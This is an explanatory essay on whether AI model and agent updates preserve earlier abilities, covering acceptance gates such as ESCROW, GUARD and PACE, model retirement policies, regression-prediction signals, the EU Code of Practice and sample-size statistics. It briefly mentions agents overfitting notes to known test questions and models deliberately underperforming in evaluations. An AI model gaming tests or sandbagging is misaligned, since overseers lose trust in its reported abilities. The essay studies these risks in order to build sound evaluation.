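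PowerPlay's rule keeps most of these skills off the list, because it allows a new task only if the current solver fails it. Suppose a solver learns to copy the pattern 1001 and, as a side effect, can copy any pattern of four digits. PowerPlay cannot then add "copy 0110", except as a task to copy it faster or with less code. The same applies to everything the initial solver could do. If a developer started PowerPlay from a trained language model, nearly everything people already used the model for would be unprotected.

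In a small invented example, the predecessor is a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. It correctly applies the full rule: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The list contains 2000, 2023 and 2024. PowerPlay then proposes the new task of answering for 2024 using only one division. The predecessor fails because it divides by 4 and then by 100. A successor that checks only divisibility by 4 passes.

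| Year | On the list? | Leap year? | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| 2023 | Yes | No | Right | Right |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right, and faster |
| 1900 | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| 2100 | No | No | Right | Wrong |

PowerPlay accepts the successor, which passes every listed task but has lost the exception for century years. A longer list might not help much, because the loss affects only 3 years in every 400. A list of 100 years drawn at random from 400 consecutive years would miss all three 42% of the time. Schmidhuber expects simpler solvers to generalise better, and they often do, but rewarding simplicity also favours solvers that drop whatever the list doesn't test.

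If the solver later loses the ability to copy 0110, this task becomes eligible for the list, because the solver now fails it. PowerPlay might relearn the skill and record it as new. The list would then show steady progress even though the solver had only recovered an old skill.

Another experiment by Srivastava and colleagues shows how much behaviour can change outside the list. A network labelled every point in a square as 0 or 1. Each new skill was to change the label of one point while keeping the labels of all the listed points. The boundary between the two labels became roughly straight early on, then curved more and more as the list grew. The listed points kept their labels, but many unlisted points changed theirs as the boundary moved. The experiment had no right answers for unlisted points, so these changes were not errors, but they would have been regressions in a system where the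 old labels mattered.

Systems built since then have the same limitation, as Pu and colleagues note in their October 2026 survey. Three examples from 2026 show how much protection a list can still provide.

### ESCROW: a floor for each category

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for maintaining an agent at a bank, BMO Financial Group. The agent checks the financial documents that people submit with mortgage applications. Its language model stays fixed, but ESCROW repeatedly rewrites its *skills*, the written procedures it follows.

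ESCROW tests each rewritten version on current cases and on a sample from a *regression pool*, which holds cases that earlier versions solved. It accepts the new version for further consideration only if, in every category c,

pass rate(new, c) ≥ (1 − ε) × pass rate(start, c)

where ε is normally 5% and "start" means the skills at the beginning of that round of maintenance. Suppose a category has 70 cases and the agent solved 56 of them at the start. The floor is 53.2, so the new version must solve at least 54. It could lose ten cases and gain eight and still pass. ESCROW therefore protects the average in each category but not each case.

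The reported pass rates also count a case as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that used to succeed on all three attempts and now succeeds on only one gets the same score, although a bank employee who runs it once would notice the difference.

In one round, this check rejected 4 of 9 candidates. Each matched or beat, on both overall accuracy and cost, a version that ESCROW had already kept, but fell below the floor in at least one category. It is less clear that the floors improve the final result. On 210 separate test cases, the agent solved 76.2% with the normal tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no floors. The margins of error are about 6 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

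The evidence for the regression pool is much stronger. Shu and colleagues took four successive batches of 210 cases, each from 15 days of the bank's work, and ran ESCROW with and without the pool. The pass rate on all the cases used so far fell from 85.7% to 70.0% without the pool, but stayed near 84% with it. The final difference was 13.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 18.

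On 210 cases that neither version had used, the agent with the pool was ahead by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10. The pool clearly protected performance on the kind of cases it stored. It is uncertain whether it also helped with new cases from the same workflow, and the study provides no evidence about other kinds of work.

Small losses can also build up across rounds. Within a round, ESCROW guards against this by always comparing candidates with the starting skills rather than with the version just before. But the next round has a new starting point. If a category lost the full 5% allowed in each of ten rounds, its pass rate would end at about 60% of the original without breaking the floor in any round.

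### GUARD: weighing gains against losses

ESCROW needs cases with known answers, but *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its agent edits its own prompts, notes and skills, again with a fixed language model. Before each task, a model turns the request and descriptions of the available tools into a checklist of requirements. It then scores the agent's attempt by the percentage of requirements met, checking some of them by running the agent's work in a test environment.

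GUARD compares the old and new versions on a stored set, or *buffer*, of tasks. Leaving aside an allowance for noise, it accepts the update only if the total gain on tasks that improved is more than twice the total loss on tasks that got worse. Suppose one of ten tasks drops by 40 points and the others gain 90 points in total. GUARD can accept this update because 90 is more than twice 40, even though one task got much worse. Its settings can also limit how many tasks may get worse.

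Zhang and colleagues prove that the average score on a fixed buffer never falls, which follows fairly directly from a rule that only accepts increases. However, the agent's own reviewer gives these scores, and they may be wrong. An earlier reviewer that did not check execution passed 12 of 54 attempts that had failed to run properly. The guarantee also covers only the tasks in each round's buffer, so it does not hold when the kind of work changes.

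GUARD was tested on four streams of tasks in which the kind of work changed without warning, for example from using software tools to querying databases. Each stream had two to four blocks of tasks, 12 in all. GUARD's average on a stream never fell after a block, and its measured forgetting was zero. The averages of four competing methods fell after 3 to 8 of the 12 blocks. GUARD finished with an average of 73.2%, compared with 69.9% for the unmodified agent and 72.4% for the best competitor.

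GUARD's measured forgetting was exactly zero partly because it keeps separate notes for each set of tools and shows the agent only the relevant section. If an update left the notes for a test task unchanged, the researchers reused the earlier result instead of running the task again. This is similar to PowerPlay's component tracking and is reasonable while the model and tools stay fixed, but it would not detect a problem caused by a change to either. A version of GUARD with a single set of notes also had no measured forgetting, though its final average was slightly lower, at 72.4%.

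Across several benchmarks, GUARD accepted 19 updates after running the tasks. On separate test tasks, 15 of these updates did better than the unmodified agent and 4 tied with it. This is encouraging, but the comparison is with the original agent, on the kind of task GUARD was learning at the time. It does not show that each update was as good as the version just before it, or that other kinds of task were unaffected.

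### Pass-to-pass tests

Programmers often check a change to a codebase with two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after the change, while *pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and should still pass. These are the two conditions in PowerPlay's third step, applied to a codebase.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, build this check into the training of a coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code. In 1,000 of the 1,700 training tasks, the model receives a fixed snapshot of a real codebase and a request for a change. Its reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested change, that it passes. If it fails any pass-to-pass test, which checks existing behavior, the reward is zero, so the model cannot make up for breaking an old feature by adding new ones. For example, a model that passes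 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests and all 100 pass-to-pass tests gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of the 100 gets zero.

The trained model scored between 4.7 and 20.0 points higher than the original on all six coding benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. They report only one training run, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the penalty for broken tests. On one benchmark, 84% of the original model's failed attempts still passed every pass-to-pass test, which suggests that broken features caused only a minority of its failures. The other 700 training tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so the penalty never applied to them.

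These tests protect the program that the model edits, not the model's own abilities. Training on code could have made Kimi K2.7 Code worse at translation, and neither the reward nor the six benchmarks would have revealed it. Even for the program, the tests cover only behaviour that someone wrote a test for. In about half the tasks with codebases, though, the task's author added hidden tests to those that came with the code.

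### What an entry should record

A list is useful only if people can still run its entries years later. PowerPlay stores each task in read-only memory, together with the solver that learned it, the program that found the update and, where relevant, a recording of the attempt. An entry for a language model or an agent needs more detail because many other things can affect the result.

| What to record | What it allows a later tester to do |
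|---|---|
| The exact input, including files and the starting state of any software | Set the same task |
| The success test and any reference answers | Apply the same standard |
| Limits on time, tokens and attempts | Avoid giving one version more resources |
| The model version, prompt, tools, harness and sampling settings | Reproduce the conditions of the original success |
| The number of attempts and successes | Distinguish a reliable skill from a lucky run |
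| A full recording of at least one attempt | Regrade it, or find out where a later version goes wrong |
| The skills, notes or other components used | Choose which tasks to rerun after a change |
| The reason for including the task, and when to retire it | Remove it without hiding a regression |

The success test must not change along with the system. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system revised its skills and its evaluation methods together. Without fixed reference points, one of its tests for written reports eventually passed almost everything. If the grader is a language model, its provider may eventually withdraw it, so the entry should also include examples of answers that passed and failed, which a tester can use to check a replacement grader.

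Recordings are particularly important when the outside world changes. If an agent once booked a train ticket and its successor fails, the successor may have lost the skill, or the railway may have changed its website. Schmidhuber proposes feeding the recorded inputs to the successor and checking that it takes the same actions. This often takes fewer resources than repeating the task in its real environment, and it avoids mistaking a change in the world for a lost skill.

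However, requiring a language-model agent to repeat the same actions is too strict, because there may be many good ways to book a ticket. Once the successor does something different, the recording also contains no response to the new action, so a fair retest needs a working copy of the old environment. This is fairly easy for a codebase, where a tester can restore a particular version, but much harder for a live website.

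### List size, cost and outdated tasks

A longer list protects more skills but costs more to run. One of ESCROW's candidates used about $1.20 of computation per case. At that price, a list of 10,000 cases would cost $12,000 per candidate, or $108,000 for a round of nine candidates. Shu and colleagues name the cost of evaluation as their main bottleneck.

Rerunning a fixed number of old cases limits the amount of testing, but the sample covers a smaller share of the list as the list grows. Suppose a developer adds 150 solved cases each month and reruns 50 old ones before every update. The sample covers a third of the list after one month and a thirtieth after ten. ESCROW chooses old cases according to the skills they depend on, so the sample has to grow with the number of skills instead of the number of cases. This requires knowing which skills a change could affect.

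Old entries also go out of date, and some were faulty from the start. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, produced version 4, they removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3 and fixed 19 others, so more than a third of the list changed. A model trained by Mehta and colleagues scored 12.1% on version 3 and 7.6% on version 4. Anyone who tested a predecessor on version 3 and its successor on version 4 could have mistaken such a drop for a regression.

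Faulty tasks left on the list can block good updates or reward bad answers. But if developers may remove any task they consider faulty, they will be tempted to look for faults mainly in the tasks that the new version fails. They should decide which tasks to remove before seeing the new version's results or, if they can't, check the tasks it passes just as carefully as those it fails.

If a tester corrects a task on the list, the predecessor's success on the old version is little evidence that it could pass the new one. Schmidhuber treats the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, and the same reasoning applies to a task with a corrected test. The tester can sometimes regrade the recording of the old attempt, but if the instructions or the environment have changed, someone has to run the predecessor again.

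## Does keeping the earlier version runnable solve the problem?

A list of solved tasks limits checks to the tasks somebody thought to include. A developer who keeps the predecessor runnable can choose tasks later. If a user reports that the updated assistant no longer reconciles accounts properly, the developer can give the same accounts to both versions, even if nobody tested this kind of work before the update.

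Keeping the predecessor runnable works for any task that somebody can state, including kinds of work that did not exist when the developer released the update. It also lets testers improve on earlier tests by adding new attempts, which they could not do with only a record of the old ones. They can run the predecessor twice to measure noise, add scenarios to a test that had too few, or try a prompt that nobody knew about at the time.

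Keeping the earlier version runnable still does not settle the strict claim. A tester can run it to find out whether it solves a given task, but only one task at a time, and only if several other things are still available.

### What a comparison still needs

Running the predecessor shows how it would answer, but that answer may be wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, describe a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. A tester without the answer key would know only that the two versions disagree.

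Disagreement between the two versions is poor evidence, on its own, that the newer one has lost an ability. In that update, 365 of 3,000 exam questions went from right to wrong, and the change in accuracy implies that about 430 went from wrong to right. A tester who treated the older version's answers as correct would have reported all of these changes as regressions, although only 46% of them were.

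For open-ended work, comparing two answers may be easier than grading one. A lawyer can often say which of two draft letters is better without defining a good letter. But the worse letter may still be good enough to send, so a preference for the predecessor's letter does not prove that the successor can no longer write an acceptable one.

The tester also needs the prompts, tools, sampling settings and serving software that the predecessor used, and these can disappear separately from the model. OpenAI plans to shut down three services on 30 November 2026: stored reusable prompts, a tool for building agents, and a system for running evaluations. A customer who built a regression test on one of them has to move it elsewhere, even if the models it tests are still running. Fine-tuned models shut down with their base models, so customers can also lose predecessors they trained themselves.

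A change in the outside world can also hide the loss of an ability. If an update leaves an agent unable to book train tickets, and the railway then rebuilds its website so that the old version can't book them either, running both versions will show no difference.

Finally, somebody has to choose the tasks. If the developer waits for complaints, users find the regressions first. The developer could instead send a copy of every live request to both versions for two weeks before release. This would cover real work, but it would roughly double the computation and leave many disagreements to grade. It would also miss anything that users did not need during those two weeks, such as help with an annual tax return.

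### Who can run a retired model?

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic therefore continues to retire models, but it promises to preserve their *weights* (the trained parameters) for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers all publicly released models and, from then on, models in significant internal use.

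Anthropic should therefore be able to load an old Claude model and test it years later, but its customers usually can't. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access to models they need for comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

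Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. The company makes no commitment to do the same for every model.

Anthropic also plans to interview models when it retires them, and to keep the transcripts with its own analysis of how people used each model. These records may have other uses, but a model's account of itself is weak evidence of which tasks it could do.

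OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised ones, but previews may get only about two weeks. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI does not promise in its policy to preserve weights. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, both from August 2025, are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that, most people outside OpenAI will be unable to rerun the comparison in which GPT-5 Mini was much worse than GPT-4o Mini at grading relevance, even if someone thinks of a better prompt.

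People who use ChatGPT directly can get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had withdrawn the model once already, when it released GPT-5, but restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas. OpenAI's *Model release notes* give a notice period of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

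There is less evidence about other companies. In November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that public promises to preserve weights were unusual at the time. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer decides.

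If only the developer can run the predecessor, customers who suspect a regression have to trust the developer's account of it. The developer could reduce this problem by running outsiders' tests on the predecessor at their request, without keeping it continuously available to the public.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

When both versions are available but nobody can grade their answers, some measurable feature of the models' behaviour might still indicate that an ability has been lost. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 on five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated the update from Llama 2 to 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger that the old one had few correct answers to lose. Each model answered every question once, with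 randomness turned off.

They compared the following signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How probable the model considers the option or words it chose | One |
| Logit margin | The gap between the scores of its two best options | One |
| Attention entropy | How widely it spreads its attention over the prompt | One |
| Output divergence | How much the versions' probabilities for the options differ | Both |
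| Likelihood drift | How much more probable one version finds an answer than the other does | Both |
| Token-level divergence | How much their predictions differ at each token of an answer | Both |
| Representation drift | How much their internal states differ on the same text | Both |

Logit margin, attention entropy and output divergence apply only to multiple-choice questions, while likelihood drift and token-level divergence apply only to longer answers. For an answer written by the new version, likelihood drift is

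drift = NLL(old) − NLL(new)

where NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to each token. If the new version gives every token a probability of 0.8 and the old version gives it 0.4, the drift is about 0.69. A large value means that the old version would have been unlikely to write this answer.

Sheng and Lu judge the signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen loss gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept answer. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. The new model's confidence is their baseline, because it is easy to calculate and available for every update. A signal could do well by itself merely by duplicating this information, so they measure its *added value*:

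added value = AUROC(confidence and signal) − AUROC(confidence alone)

They fit a simple statistical model on four-fifths of the data, calculate the AUROC on the remaining fifth, and average the results over the five possible splits. This main test includes only questions the old model answered correctly. The table gives the range across the five updates, using likelihood drift on the new version's answer.

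| Benchmark | Share of correct answers lost | AUROC of confidence alone | Added value of likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | Not applicable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 | Not applicable |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
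| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the other signals rarely did much better than the new model's confidence. Sheng and Lu leave output divergence out of this comparison because it directly measures whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, confidence was usually enough. Likelihood drift and token-level divergence helped more on MATH and the programming tests, but no signal was best for every task or update. Combining several cross-version signals rarely did better than using the best one.

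Sheng and Lu hypothesize that this depends on the form of the answer. They reason that a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it contains most of the useful information, whereas a program can look fluent and still fail because of one line. The evidence for the pattern is uneven. They call a pattern recurring if a signal helps in at least three of the five updates, which would happen half the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because each update has only 10 to 17 losses. The evidence is better for MBPP, where likelihood drift helped in four of the five updates.

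They also tested whether updates mainly break answers to the questions that were hardest for the old model, using its low confidence as a measure of difficulty. Low confidence predicted losses fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84. It was a weaker predictor on mathematics (0.54 to 0.70) and often close to chance on programming (0.44 to 0.70). But in the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship on MMLU-Pro reversed (0.30), and the update tended to break answers in which the old model had been more confident.

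These results are a reason to retest more than the tasks that were difficult for the predecessor, because an update may also break tasks that the predecessor completed without apparent difficulty. However, confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a model can be confident about a program that it only just got right.

### Sending risky requests to the old model

If a signal can identify likely losses, a service could run the new model by default and use the old one for the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu call this *selective fallback*. Selective fallback has to work without knowing which questions the old model would answer correctly, which makes losses harder to predict.

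On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 when the evaluation included every question. Low confidence suggests the new model is wrong, but the old model may be wrong too. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the old model was right on only about 22% of the questions the new one got wrong. Some cross-version signals held up better. For the Llama update on MBPP, the AUROC of likelihood drift fell only from 0.74 to 0.72.

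Sheng and Lu then tried sending 10% of requests to the old model in three cases. Choosing those requests at random would catch about 10% of the losses.

| Update and benchmark | Losses caught by confidence | Losses caught by a cross-version signal | Accuracy change with the cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
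| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

In the first case, the cross-version signal repaired 12 of 45 losses, but overall accuracy still fell because the old model gave wrong answers to other questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The only clear improvement, in the Gemma update, was about 3 more correct programs out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so they present this as a proof of concept and say a real service would need to calibrate its signal separately.

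Routing some tasks to the predecessor can lower the total solved, because updates usually gain more tasks than they lose. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the successor solved 760, having lost 60 and gained 120. A perfect router would send exactly the 60 lost tasks to the predecessor, and the combined system would solve 820 with no regressions. A router that picked 10% of tasks at random would recover about 6 and give up about 12, leaving 754. A better router that caught 30% of the losses, or 18 tasks, would raise the total only if it sent fewer than 18 of the 120 gained tasks to the predecessor. It would have to be more than twice as likely to select a lost task as a gained one.

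Keeping the earlier version runnable moves the problem to the router, which has to predict which version will do better on each new request, including on kinds of task that nobody has tested. A wrong choice can cause a regression even though a model that could do the task is still running. The combined system also needs its own regression tests, because changing the router can break tasks even if neither model changes.

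Cross-version signals also require the service to run both models on every request, even if it shows the user only one answer. The token-level signals need detailed probabilities and compatible vocabularies, which is why Sheng and Lu studied only open-weight models. A customer who uses a model through a provider's interface may be unable to calculate these signals. The fallback also stops working when the provider shuts down the old model.

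Users can sometimes choose the right model for each task themselves. A writer who knows that the old model produces better ideas for her stories can select it for that work and use the new one for everything else. Users can do this without a general theory of which tasks an update breaks, but it helps only with losses they have noticed, and only while the provider offers both models.

### The reference model in the EU's Code of Practice

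The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a useful comparison from regulation. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter concerns *systemic risks*, such as models helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

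Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, allow a developer to compare a new model with a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
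- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, and knows of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The Code accepts "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art, but the appendix does not name any. Developers may disregard small capability increases that do not materially increase the risk, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty.

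A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer need not give outside evaluators free access to it after release. The developer still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the process it skipped.

This test limits increases in risk, not losses of ability. Because lower scores are acceptable, a successor that could no longer translate, write programs or do arithmetic could pass easily. Reversing the inequality would require every score to be at least as high as the predecessor's, which is a version of the floor reading of non-regression.

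A new model can also be riskier than its predecessor even if their scores are equal. It could lose the ability to do 100 harmless tasks and gain the ability to do 100 dangerous ones without any change in its total score. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by also requiring developers to consider new risk scenarios and known differences between the models.

A developer who wants to pass a non-regression test can benefit from testing the predecessor badly, whereas under the Code it can benefit from testing the successor badly, because low scores help the successor qualify. The Code therefore requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. A non-regression test would need the same requirement for the predecessor, and evaluators can meet it only if the old model and its tools still run.

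## How much can a finite sample of tasks establish?

A developer who can run both versions still has time to compare them on only some tasks. Statistics can extend the results to tasks outside the sample only if the developer drew the sample at random from a stated distribution.

Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from those the predecessor reliably solves, and the successor solves all of them. If the update had broken a share r of such tasks, the successor would solve all 300 with probability (1 − r)^300. This probability falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the update broke at most about 1% of such tasks. For n tasks without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

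For example, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports an upper limit of about 0.19% on the error rate of a method that made no errors in 2,000 simulated runs. The paper's formula gives a slightly higher limit than 3/n.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. Three hundred tasks that a developer chose by hand give no such limit, however difficult they are. A low loss rate can hide the complete loss of a rare skill. If an update removes a skill that 0.5% of tasks require, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including no task that needs it.

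### Non-inferiority tests

Most updates break something, so testers more often need to check the average reading, which allows a drop smaller than some margin. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because it is based on the assumption that the two versions are equally good (the *null hypothesis*), and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by running too few tests.

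A *non-inferiority test*, common in clinical trials, starts from the opposite assumption, with the null hypothesis that the successor is worse by at least the margin m. The tester approves the update only if the results are strong enough to reject this hypothesis, so running too few tests makes approval less likely.

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the tester can score each task +1 if the successor gained it, −1 if the successor lost it, and 0 if the two results agree. Let Δ be the average of these scores and d the share of tasks on which the results differ. The standard error is

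SE = √((d − Δ²)/n)

and a one-sided 5% test approves the update if

Δ − 1.645 × SE > −m

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the successor gained 120 and lost 60. The average change is +6 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the left side of the inequality is 3.8 points. The update passes whatever margin is chosen, even though the success rate on spreadsheet formulas fell from 70% to 36%.

A tester can use the same quantities to plan the size of a test. If the two versions are equally good, the number of tasks that gives the successor an 80% chance of passing is

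n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m²

| Margin | Tasks needed if results differ on 10% | Tasks needed if results differ on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 690 | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 24,700 | 61,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. The higher disagreement rate is realistic, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had different results on about 26% of exam questions in Sheng and Lu's study. A successor that is better needs fewer tasks. With 10% disagreement and a true gain of 1 point, about 1,500 tasks are enough for the 1-point margin.

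Giving both versions the same tasks saves a lot of testing. If each version solved 70% of tasks and the tester drew a separate random sample for each, the 1-point margin would require about 26,000 tasks per version instead of 6,200.

Many published gates use far smaller samples. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), the gate for one set of office tasks runs only 20 tasks, so each task is worth 5 percentage points. An unchanged agent scored 55% on one pass and 30% on the next.

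### Losing a skill without failing the test

Suppose 0.5% of tasks require currency conversion. The predecessor solved all of them, the successor solves none, and the two are equally good at everything else, so the true average has fallen by half a percentage point. This update passes about a third of the time with a 1-point margin and 6,200 tasks, and about two-thirds of the time with a 3-point margin and 690 tasks. If small gains on other tasks offset the loss, the true average is unchanged and the update passes 80% of the time in both cases.

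The larger sample would contain about 31 currency tasks, and the successor would fail all of them. Anyone who looked at those tasks as a group would notice the failure immediately, but in the average they are only 31 of the several hundred tasks on which the versions disagree.

The obvious remedy is to test each category separately. For 100 categories with a 3-point margin, 690 tasks per category, or 69,000 in all, is too few. Each category has only an 80% chance of passing when the successor is as good as its predecessor, so the chance that all 100 pass is almost zero. Giving an equally good successor an 80% chance of passing every test takes about 2,240 tasks per category, or 224,000 in all. With a 1-point margin, the total is about 2 million.

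These totals include no correction for running 100 tests. The developer doesn't need one if it approves an update only when every category passes, because a category that has lost 3 points still has only a 5% chance of passing its own test. The developer does need a correction if it instead uses ordinary significance tests to search for damaged categories, because about five of 100 undamaged categories would give a false alarm.

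Rare categories are also hard to sample. Finding 690 currency tasks among ordinary requests would mean going through about 138,000 requests. A tester who writes the tasks instead can reach 690 much sooner, but the result then applies to the tester's idea of currency conversion, which may differ from what users request. ESCROW's category floors avoid most of this sampling by comparing observed pass rates without requiring statistical confidence, so chance alone can push a small category above or below its floor.

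### Fixed and rolling baselines

A margin that is harmless for one update can allow a serious loss over many. With a *rolling baseline*, the developer compares each successor with the version just before it. If each of twenty updates may lose up to 1 percentage point, the system can go from 80% to 60% without any update breaking the rule. This problem is known as *bio-creep*, and Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with analysing it in a 2021 study of medical prediction software.

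The rule allows a total loss of at most 20 points, and a good test would usually catch an update that loses a full point. But an update that loses half a point passes the 6,200-task test about a third of the time. A developer who keeps proposing new versions until one passes could install twenty such updates and lose 10 points.

With a *fixed baseline*, the developer compares every successor with the same original version, so the total loss allowed after twenty updates is still 1 point. The developer needs the original's results on the test tasks, or the original itself if the tasks change.

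A fixed baseline does not protect later improvements. If version 1 is the baseline and version 10 scores 15 points higher, version 11 can lose all 15 points and still pass. The developer could raise the baseline whenever a version is clearly better than the current baseline, and never lower it. The improvement needs to be clear because the highest observed score is often a lucky one.

Neither kind of baseline stops a series of updates from gradually replacing old skills with new ones, as long as the average holds up.

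### Why reusing a test set biases acceptance

Developers deliberately reuse regression tests because results from the same tasks are easier to compare. But when they also use those tasks to choose which of many proposed updates to accept, the accepted updates' scores tend to be too high. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes.

Choosing the best of several candidates can make it look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on 400 tasks, every candidate is exactly as good as the current version, and each candidate's results differ from the current version's on 10% of tasks. The standard error of each measured difference is 1.6 points, so the best of the 20 will appear, on average, about 3 points better than the current version by chance alone.

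Repeated testing also makes mistaken approvals more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a useless update, the chance of approving at least one in 20 independent tests of useless updates is 64%.

The third problem is that later candidates depend on earlier results. An agent that learns which test questions it got wrong can write notes that help only with those questions. Its next score will then rise without any improvement on new tasks. Using fresh test tasks in each round would prevent this, but the other two problems would remain.

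The simplest acceptance gate, often called *greedy*, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this gate on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts another model kept editing. The gate used 40 test problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether each accepted edit had helped. When no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied between runs, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these did not improve performance on the separate problems, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse.

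### Betting on paired results

PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and PACE ignores every task on which their results agree. An imaginary stake starts at 1. Each task that only the candidate solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each task that only the current version solves halves it. PACE accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20.

If the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks, so PACE can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5^8 = 25.6), but with one loss it takes ten wins.

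In an experiment with one real improvement mixed in with useless edits, PACE accepted the improvement and no other edit in all five runs. With the variable agent and no large improvement to find, it accepted fewer than one edit per run on average.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. In a run that tests 20 useless candidates, it allows one false acceptance on average. PACE's limit also covers only candidates that are no better on balance. A candidate that gains 30 tasks but breaks 10 that used to work takes the stake to 187, well above the threshold.

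### Limiting errors over a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of *ever* accepting an update that brings no improvement. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that modifies itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give each test a share of a total error allowance, for example

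α(k) = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]

for the kth test. The first test may make a mistake with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the tenth with 0.045%. However many tests follow, these probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The guarantee requires a random sample drawn after the candidate is final, so that nobody could have adjusted the candidate to fit it.

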